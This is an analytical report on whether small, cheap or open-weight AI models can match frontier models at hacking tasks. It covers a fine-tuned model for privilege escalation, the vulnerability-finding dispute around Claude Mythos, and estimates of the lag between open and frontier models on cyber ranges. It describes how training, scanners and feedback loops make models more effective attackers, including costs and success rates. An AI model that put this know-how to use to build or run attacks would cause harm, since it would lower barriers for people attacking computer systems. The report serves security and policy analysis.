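The trained model did better than Gemma 4 31B, which has almost eight times as many parameters. But imitation added 38 points and reinforcement learning only 14, so most of the improvement came from copying a larger model. Imitation may also have made reinforcement learning possible. In the March version, the original model failed all ten runs on four scenarios, so reinforcement learning would have had few or no successes to build on. After imitation, the model succeeded in at least seven of ten runs on each.

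The 20-round limit favours models that need few rounds. After five rounds, the trained model had a success rate of 78.3%, against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V3.2 was slower, but its success rate in the March tests rose from 65.8% at 20 rounds to 94.2% at 60. Its score in the table therefore greatly understates how useful it would be to an attacker with time for more rounds. Extra rounds did little for the original Qwen3 4B, which went from 42.1% to 47.5% in a separate set of runs.

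In those separate runs, the researchers also changed the agent's general instructions. The original model's success rate within 20 rounds ranged from 22% to 42%, while the trained model's stayed between 88% and 92%. The main comparison used the instructions that suited the original model best, so it did not exaggerate the gain by giving that model poor instructions.

### What it cost

Normann and colleagues put the cost of each successful run at about $0.002 for the trained model, including electricity and wear on a consumer graphics card. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $0.18 per success, or 83 times as much.

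The model runs on ordinary hardware, but training it took four data-centre chips about 13 hours. Renting the chips to repeat the final training run would cost about $121, excluding the cost of collecting the examples, trying other settings and testing the result. Even so, computing costs would stop few people from doing something similar. Expertise and preparation are probably the larger obstacles.

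### Where the trained model failed

All eight of the trained model's failures were on the one kind of weakness that the researchers had left out of training. It succeeded in two of ten runs on that scenario and in all 110 runs on the other 11. Its overall score of 93.3% would therefore have been much lower on a test with more unfamiliar scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time on the unfamiliar scenario too.

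In one failed run, the model noticed the relevant weakness in the first round but then kept trying actions that didn't work until it reached the 60-round limit. As in the firmware experiment, noticing a problem was easier than working out what to do about it.

The first version of the study gave more reason to expect skills to transfer. Its trained model succeeded in nine of ten runs on the same unfamiliar scenario, up from two before training. Normann and colleagues suggested at the time that training had helped the model use knowledge it already had. The November model, trained in a similar way from the same starting point, did not repeat that success. The evidence on transfer is mixed, and it is thin because it comes from one unfamiliar scenario with ten runs per model.

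### Better software instead of training

Researchers have also tried to improve small models at this task without training them. In an April 2026 experiment, they added five features to the agent software and tested several models on 12 privilege-escalation scenarios. In some conditions, the agent received a short hint about where to look. They counted a scenario as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded, which is a more generous measure than the per-run success rate in the TU Wien study.

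Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each solved one of the 12 scenarios with plain software and no hints. The table shows how many each model solved with help.

| Model | Better software only | Hints only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 5 | 3 | 9 |
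| GPT-4o (closed) | not reported | 8 | not reported |

With hints and better software, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved as many scenarios as GPT-4o did with hints alone, closing gaps of seven and six scenarios respectively. WhiteRabbitNeo narrowed its gap from five scenarios to three. GPT-4o might have solved more with the better software. GPT-4o mini did have that software and solved nine scenarios.

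Without hints, better software widened the gap between the models. GPT-4o mini went from solving one scenario to five, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each went from one to two. The researchers concluded that small models struggled mainly to discover a weakness, which includes recognizing useful information they have already seen. The models often ignored such information. A hint does part of the discovery for them, much as detailed feedback from the hidden grader did in the firmware experiment.

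The trained TU Wien model needed no hints, so training can apparently teach a small model where to look, at least for the kinds of weakness it has practised on. Newer models are also better even before this training. The untrained Qwen3 4B succeeded in 41% of its runs without hints, although it is smaller than all the 2024 models used in the April experiment.

### Matching a frontier model on one task

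Privilege escalation is unusually suitable for this kind of training because an attempt takes a few minutes, success is unmistakable, and a program can generate as many practice machines as the trainer wants. Every test machine had a weakness to find, so Normann and colleagues did not measure whether the model would stop, or report a nonexistent weakness, on a well-configured machine. This omission matters more to a security tester than to an attacker, who may lose little by trying and failing.

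The need for resettable machines gives real targets limited protection, because a model that has already made its mistakes in training may need only a few rounds on the real target. The 93.3% is the success rate of single runs, whereas the Princeton model's best score depended on retries. If the practice machines resemble the target, much of the trial and error therefore happens during training, where defenders can't see it.

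These results do not make the TU Wien model comparable to Claude Opus 4.7 in general. Normann and colleagues tested their model only on privilege escalation. Claude had no special training for the test, and it can also write software, analyse unfamiliar programs and plan longer projects. Two models can perform equally well on one task (narrow parity) without matching each other across the range of tasks that a capable attacker might need (broad parity).

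A capability threshold can concern either one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cybersecurity, and a model can reach either in more than one way. To reach the lower level, High, a model must remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, which takes many skills, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

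The higher level, Critical, has a similar structure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates its two alternatives. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a goal. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. The explanation in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concerns the first alternative, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. (These definitions may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

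A specialist model could in principle cross such a threshold, but only if its skill worked on many different systems. On the published evidence, the TU Wien model is far from either level. It exploits documented configuration mistakes, not unknown flaws, and it starts with an account on the target.

### Is one skill enough to do harm?

A model can make an attack easier by carrying out just one stage of it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or expertise that some stages require. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, studied more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and looked for the stages that hold attackers back. If privilege escalation is such a stage for a particular attacker, a cheap model that does it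 reliably could matter a great deal, even if a person or another program has to do everything else.

The same analysis also gives a reason for doubt, because making one stage easier changes little if another stage is the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard description of an attack with seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final goal. Suppose all the other stages together succeed 10% of the time. Raising the success rate of privilege escalation from 41% to 93% would then raise the success rate of the whole attack from about 4% to 9%. If the attacker cannot get into the network, that rate would stay at zero.

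Privilege escalation through known mistakes was already not especially hard for experts. In the March version of their study, Normann and colleagues cite earlier results in which human testers solved about 75% of the scenarios and conventional automated tools about 25%. The humans had different time limits and tools, so their results are only loosely comparable with the model's. Still, the results suggest that the model would help an unskilled attacker, or one with thousands of machines to search, more than a skilled attacker with a single target.

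Real attacks also involve surprises, which narrow training may not cover. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) tested agents on realistic hacking challenges and gave partial credit for checkpoints reached. The agents did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that required unusual discoveries or adapting over a long period. The best model completed only 35% of the checkpoints on average, though stronger models have appeared since. The 4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, with a perfect record on familiar weaknesses and failures on the unfamiliar one.

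However, a small model could combine several narrow skills. Normann and colleagues point out that one small model can carry many small add-ons, each trained for a different task, such as reproducing software crashes or checking repairs, without losing what it learned before. They have not tested a model with several add-ons. Each add-on would need a task that a program can repeat and check, which rules out some parts of an attack. For example, a program can't repeat the same test of a fraudulent email on an employee who has already recognized it. Something would also have to choose the right skill at each step, and in long attacks that planning may be the hardest part.

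### Why defenders want local models

The TU Wien researchers built the model for defensive work. A company that wants AI to look for weaknesses in its computers may have to give it private code, passwords and details of its network. With a closed model, that information goes to another company's servers, which some organizations cannot allow. A local model keeps it in-house. Other researchers can also rerun tests on a model whose parameters they have, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed one.

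Normann and colleagues acknowledge that the same model could help an attacker, but argue that releasing it lets others verify the results and study defences. They limited the work to publicly documented weaknesses and ran everything in isolated environments, so the study reveals no new ways to attack a computer. Those limits don't prevent someone from applying the general approach to other tasks.

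The April experiment points to defences that do not depend on controlling the models. Small models struggled most with discovering weaknesses, so its researchers recommend removing stray passwords and other information that would help an intruder find them. They also suggest planting decoys, which may waste a small model's time because small models tend to repeat failed actions. Decoys might work less well against a model trained to avoid repetition, but removing stray passwords makes sense whoever the attacker is.

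## Small models and the software flaws found by Claude Mythos

The TU Wien model exploits documented mistakes in how people set up their machines. Finding unknown flaws in software that experts have checked for decades is a different and potentially more dangerous skill. In April 2026, security companies began arguing over whether this skill requires a frontier model.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company feared what attackers could do with the same ability. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws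 first.

Mythos Preview was also far better than earlier models at writing exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. AISI also found a marked improvement on simulated networks. Skill at writing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restriction, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Limited computing capacity may have been another reason. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough capacity to serve customers.

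In June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with filters that pass requests about hacking to a weaker model. Vetted partners got the same model without those filters, under the name Mythos 5. This arrangement was still in place in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If small open models had the same abilities, restricting Mythos 5 would do little to keep those abilities from attackers.

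### What AISLE's test found

AISLE, a security start-up, challenged the restriction within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes how the company gave small, cheap or open-weight models code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicized.

The main test used a 17-year-old memory error that Mythos Preview had found and exploited in the operating system FreeBSD. Each model received the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) containing the flaw, along with some background on where the function's data came from. The models had no tools, and each gave a single answer. All eight flagged the flaw, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has only 3.6 billion active parameters.

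Results varied widely on a subtler flaw, which had survived in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Fort also tested the models on a harmless code snippet that looks like a common security mistake and, later, on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The table shows the grades Fort assigned to the six open-weight models.

| Model | Fits on one consumer card | OpenBSD flaw | Harmless snippet cleared | Repaired FreeBSD code cleared |
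|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | No | A+ | No | 3 of 3 runs |
| Kimi K2 | No | A− | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | B+ | No | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | B− | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | C | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | F | 3 of 4 runs | 2 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to explain the OpenBSD flaw fully. It has 5.1 billion active parameters but about 120 billion in total. None of the three models that fit on a consumer graphics card earned an A. Qwen3 32B classified the FreeBSD flaw as critical but the OpenBSD code as robust.

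Because the rankings changed so much between tasks, Fort concludes that no single model is best at security. Fort thinks the advantage lies in the system around the model, which chooses the code to examine, checks the results and discards the false ones. AISLE builds such a system, designed to work with any company's models, so it gains if customers accept this conclusion, while Anthropic, which sells access to Mythos, gains if they reject it.

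### The missing search and the false alarms

AISLE's test did not require models to search for the vulnerable code. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of FreeBSD files over several hours before it produced its exploit, whereas AISLE's models were given the relevant function and often a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges that the models' results are an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

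After Fort published the results, Chase Brower pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function even after developers had fixed the code. AISLE then gave six models both versions, three times each. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18, often by inventing a way around the repair. On its own, the perfect detection score is weak evidence that the models can recognize real flaws, because a model that flags almost everything would also catch them.

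False alarms matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose ten of an operating system's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw, and a model flags nine of them but also flags 5% of the sound functions. That makes about 500 false alarms and nine real ones, so only about one alarm in 57 is real. If an expert needs an hour to check each alarm, finding one flaw takes about 57 hours on average.

The rate AISLE measured on the repaired function would produce more than 6,600 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, because most functions don't resemble a flawed one as closely as the repaired function does. Even so, the example shows a weakness in Fort's argument that cheap models can make up for lower ability by reading everything, because reading more code produces more false alarms as well as finding more flaws.

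### Searching whole files

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes a test in which models had to do some of the searching themselves. Semgrep used five large models: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. It gave each model a whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times with the file containing the FreeBSD flaw and eight times with the file containing the OpenBSD flaw.

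None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer. Three named the right function as the main problem and explained part of the flaw. Another 18 mentioned the right function but gave a different bug as their main finding, and the remaining 59 missed it or returned nothing. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained at least part of the flaw in every run, but Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. Semgrep concludes that discovering a flaw is far harder than verifying one already found.

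How the work is divided also matters. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Vidoc had the model split the file into sections and gave each section to a separate agent, which could consult other files. GPT-5.4 missed the same flaw in all three runs. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run, but only partly identified flaws in two other programs.

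Vidoc's results support Fort's view that the system matters, but they come from two frontier models that already had the right file. Vidoc, which also sells security software, did not report how many false alarms the other sections produced, and the FreeBSD file alone had 42 sections.

### AISLE's reply

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection about the search. AISLE built a simple scanner that has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, look for flaws and then review its own findings several times. The scanner can search the code for text but can't run the code.

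AISLE first tested the scanner on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, about 1,650 lines long. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs and cleared the repaired file in all three. The repeated reviews had apparently eliminated its false alarms on this code but made it miss the flaw once. Qwen3 32B found the flaw in one of three runs. Fort reported no such test for the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

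These results seem to contradict Semgrep's, since a much smaller model did better than Opus 4.6 on the same file. AISLE's scanner gave its model more guidance, including examples of common memory errors. The scoring also differed, because Semgrep looked largely at whether the flaw was a model's main finding, while the scanner could report several findings for each file. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of its eight FreeBSD runs, but only after naming a different problem.

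AISLE then scanned all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's reviews. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 highest-rated ones, with help from coding assistants, and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's developers have confirmed. The computing for this and AISLE's other tests that weekend cost less than $100. This is better evidence than the first test that a model can find bugs unaided, but AISLE scanned the kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap closed model.

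*System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, a security researcher who sells training in these methods, describes an outside test of AISLE's scanner. The test ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using models that people can run at home. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the reviews, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw Mythos had found. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings passed, but nearly all were false and none was the flaw Mythos had found.

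Repeating the runs fixed the misses. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review 11 times out of 14. The false alarms remained, so clearbluejar added a step in which the model had to trace whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This step reduced Gemma's 30 findings to five, and in a separate test it kept the real FreeBSD flaw five times out of five. However, clearbluejar designed the step after reading those 30 findings, so it may work less well on unfamiliar code.

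### What running the program changes

Every filter in AISLE's scanner and clearbluejar's version has a model reread the code. Mythos Preview could also run the program. It looked for possible flaws in the code, tested them on the running software, and repeated this until it had either demonstrated a flaw or found nothing to report.

For memory errors, this loop has an excellent verifier, a standard tool that reports any improper use of memory as the program runs. Carlini and colleagues say that when they used it to check 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, all proved genuine. But the tool can confirm a flaw only if the model produces an input that triggers it. Without that input, a correct suspicion looks the same as a false alarm.

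The next table continues the example of the operating system with ten flaws, again with invented numbers. In this example, a strong model can write a working test for eight of the nine flaws it flagged, and a weak model can do so for two.

| Alarms remaining | Real | False |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 9 | 500 |
| After a second reading that removes 90% of false alarms | 8 | 50 |
| After tests by a strong model | 8 | 0 |
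| After tests by a weak model | 2 | 0 |

Testing removes the weak model's false alarms, but it also discards seven of the nine real flaws the model found. That would be a poor result for a defender, who wants to repair all ten flaws, but an attacker may need only one. An attacker can also reset open-source software and try again after a failed attempt, so the number of tries is less of an obstacle than the skill needed to write a working test.

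Some flaws have no such verifier. A login system that lets the wrong person in doesn't crash or misuse memory, so a tool can't easily tell that anything has gone wrong. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm these flaws as reliably.

Mythos Preview's own false-alarm rate is unknown. Anthropic reported that experts reviewed 198 flaws and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. Bruce Schneier and David Lie object in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that this doesn't show how often the model wrongly flags sound code before any filtering. When someone used Mythos to scan curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the maintainers accepted only one of the five supposedly confirmed security flaws, and it was minor. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) nevertheless concludes that Mythos Preview produces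 fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because its skill at writing exploits helps it check its findings.

### Recognizing, finding and exploiting

Much of the dispute came from treating three skills as one: recognizing a flaw in code that someone has picked out, finding a flaw in a large program without help, and exploiting a flaw. The studies tested different skills and gave the models different amounts of help.

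| Study | Models | What they received | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | Eight small, cheap or open-weight models | The flawed function | Recognizing |
| Semgrep | Five large models | The function or the whole file | Recognizing, and finding within a file |
| Vidoc Security | Two frontier models | The right file | Finding within a file |
| Fort, scanner | Six models, two of them small and open | The right file, or the whole kernel for one closed model | Finding |
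| clearbluejar | Two small open models | About 50 files | Finding |
| Carlini and colleagues | Mainly Mythos Preview | Whole programs | Finding and exploiting |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mythos Preview and other models | Known flaws | Exploiting |

On this evidence, small open models can recognize some serious flaws and find at least one fairly simple flaw among dozens of files, if someone sorts through the false alarms. None of the studies that challenged Anthropic had a small model write an exploit and run it. Fort did ask models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defences were missing. Their outlines were plausible, but nobody tested them, and none included the method Mythos Preview used to get around a limit on the size of the attack. Fort expects access to tools to narrow the gap.

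Fort later restricted the claim to finding flaws. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort argues that AISLE's full system matches Mythos at this task and cites public records that credit AISLE and Anthropic with three recent FreeBSD flaws each. Fort has also said that AISLE found six flaws in curl that Mythos missed. These counts depend on how hard each company looked and how many of its findings are public. AISLE does not say that small models made these discoveries. Epoch AI is unsure how much Mythos Preview improved the ability to find flaws, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time.

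The evidence on exploiting flaws is much clearer. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on tests that mostly measure this skill. Cheng and colleagues describe two such tests, in which models start with a known flaw and can run their attempts. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and Mythos Preview took full control of that component in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same agent software, and the only other success on the public scoreboard, in two cases, relied on a private system. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases in two-hour runs, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

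Opus 4.6 had the same kind of feedback loop in these tests and was a frontier model only two months before Mythos Preview appeared. If the loop could not make up for the difference between those two models, it was unlikely, at least at that date, to do so for a model small enough to run at home. The ability may spread through better models instead. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models with Mythos-level abilities would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

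## Simulated networks and the time lag of open models

Whether Mythos-level abilities become widely available within 6 to 12 months depends on how closely open-weight models follow the frontier. Researchers measure this as lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates of the lag in hacking skills are mostly four to seven months. These estimates are for open-weight models far too large to run on a home computer, and there is much less evidence on small ones.

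### How to measure lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag of an open model released on date *D* with score *S* as *D* − *T*, where *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in January, 50 in March and 70 in June, and an open-weight model scores 50 in July. The lag is four months, even though the frontier is 20 points ahead. Similarly, in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

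A lag of four months at a score of 50 doesn't show how long open models will take to reach 70. Researchers can measure lag only for levels that an open model has already reached, so the figures give little information about the period just after frontier models improve sharply.

The method also tends to make the lag look longer than it is, a bias that *How far behind are open models?* compares to the winner's curse. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and testers typically run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early by luck.

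### The 32-step network and what the runs cost

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each task tested a specific skill, such as cryptography or analysing an unfamiliar program. At every level of difficulty from novice to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

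The lag was longer on cyber ranges. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, spans about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and the attacker starts with network access. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled after step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a frontier model for hacking.

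AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for the next step or because they could not sustain a long plan. Better agent software might help a model keep to its plan, but it would not supply a missing skill. AISI gives the range results less weight than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

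A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the true costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could buy 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so the lower price is a real saving. But 71 runs on The Last Ones would help little if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

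### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Later in July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi K3. The table gives the results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with more exact ExploitBench scores from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The ExploitBench score reflects how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each flaw.

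| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so their scores are higher than an ordinary customer could get from them. CAISI also charted an estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability, but that estimate is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error.

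The assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps on the same range, so Kimi K3's 17 steps in July put it about five months behind. Under a strict reading of the rule, Opus 4.6 doesn't count as a match because 16 is less than 17. The match might instead be Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps in April, and the lag would then be about three months. When frontier models improve in large jumps, a difference of one step can change the estimate by two months.

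Kimi K3's poor results at writing exploits suggest a longer lag for that skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that the next leading open model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring exploit writing. Open models are also getting better at writing exploits. In another Epoch AI study that month, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. That task is probably easier than ExploitBench in one respect, because a published fix shows where the flaw is and how the developers closed it.

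On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. The next table shows how often each model completed the attack, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

| Range | Situation | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
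| Doing Life | Attacker starts inside; every machine runs antivirus software | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Attacker starts outside with no password; one website is deliberately vulnerable | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Designers planted no route in and know of none | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each run could use up to 200 million tokens, and a successful Kimi run cost about $42. With so few attempts, AISI cannot rule out modest differences between the models. Both models averaged about 20 of the 23 steps on Doing Life, which supports the view that they are close in capability.

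Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. For network attacks, this fits the May prediction about Mythos-level models. The three ranges did not test exploit writing, the skill that most clearly set Mythos Preview apart.

### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates use different measures. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes a study that compared models by the longest hacking task they could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimated that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025.

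| Source | Open model | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models from January to September | Internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 |
| 4o4 AI, 2026 | GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Mostly exploit writing | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | about 4.5 |
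| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models | General ability | 4 on average |

The estimates differ partly because they test different skills, and open models have lagged most on writing exploits and on long attacks. The estimates also depend on which closed model is used for comparison. In its December estimate, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, from June, but the lag should be measured from the first closed model to reach that level. If Mythos Preview, announced in April, would have done as well on the new ranges, the lag would be more than six months, close to Epoch AI's figure.

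Estimates of the lag also vary with the release date used. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish the weights until November, and nobody could remove its safeguards before then. A single model can also distort a series. *How far behind are open models?* records Kimi K2.5 as ten months behind on one measurement because it was the first open model to cross a threshold that a closed model had crossed ten months earlier.

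These differences make it hard to tell whether the gap is closing. In August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) described it as "real but narrowing". The fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 supports that, but the later estimates show no further fall.

### From open models to home computers

None of the open models in these tests would run on a gaming card. Kimi K3, which is as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, would fill the memory of about 44 of the best gaming cards even at 4 bits per parameter. Size is only a partial obstacle, because a person without the hardware can rent access to the model, as the $42 runs show. But the company renting it out could notice what the customer is doing and cut them off, which can't happen with a small model on a home computer.

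The best-known figure for such models is still Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that those able to run on a single top gaming card, which cost less than $2,500, lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on a set of hard science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI used four measures of general ability, none of which tested hacking. It also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

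Epoch AI has not updated that estimate, but its May 2026 data allow a rough check. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models in the firmware experiment, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind on these figures. But the Qwen score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, so the lag could be as short as three months or longer than a year.

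There seem to be no public results for small open models on cyber ranges. AISI chose models that might lead the open-weight field, so it had little reason to test small ones. The closest evidence comes from the Princeton study, which tested models on puzzles, and TU Wien's tests on single machines, neither of which requires a model to move through a network. Even the much larger DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, so a small model released around the same time would probably have stalled early.

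The models that reports call "smaller" are not always small or open. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes findings published in August 2026 by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. XBOW's middle class includes Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2. These models are cheaper than frontier models, but none is a small open model, and GLM-5.2 is the only one of the four that CyberScoop identifies as open-weight.

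Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says cheaper models can now overtake frontier ones because users can afford to run them for longer. Six months earlier, he says, this did not work because open models got lost on long, complex tasks. If he is right, extra time in a feedback loop helps only once a model is good enough to stay on course, and small models may not have reached that point on network attacks. CyberScoop gives no success rates at equal cost, so the claim that cheaper models can overtake frontier ones rests on Ziegler's account.

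XBOW also found that interaction with the running target mattered more than access to its source code. GPT-5.5 without the code did better than the older GPT-5 with it, and Mythos Preview performed much worse without access to the live site. Feedback from the real system therefore helps strong models too, as it did in the larger firmware study.

### When a steady lag reaches small models

The lag estimates suggest that open-weight models will eventually reach any level of ability that closed models have reached, provided they stay a steady number of months behind the frontier. Small open models would reach it later, as developers learn to fit more ability into fewer parameters. On this argument, a feedback loop mainly changes when a small model crosses a dangerous level, because better small models would eventually have crossed it without the loop.

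The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In AISI's tests of larger budgets, twenty times as many tokens made one model's time horizon about six times as long. That is 2.6 doublings, or about 12 months of progress at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one. By this rough estimate, an attacker who let a model run for longer might reach a given level of ability a year or more before a test with the small budget would suggest.

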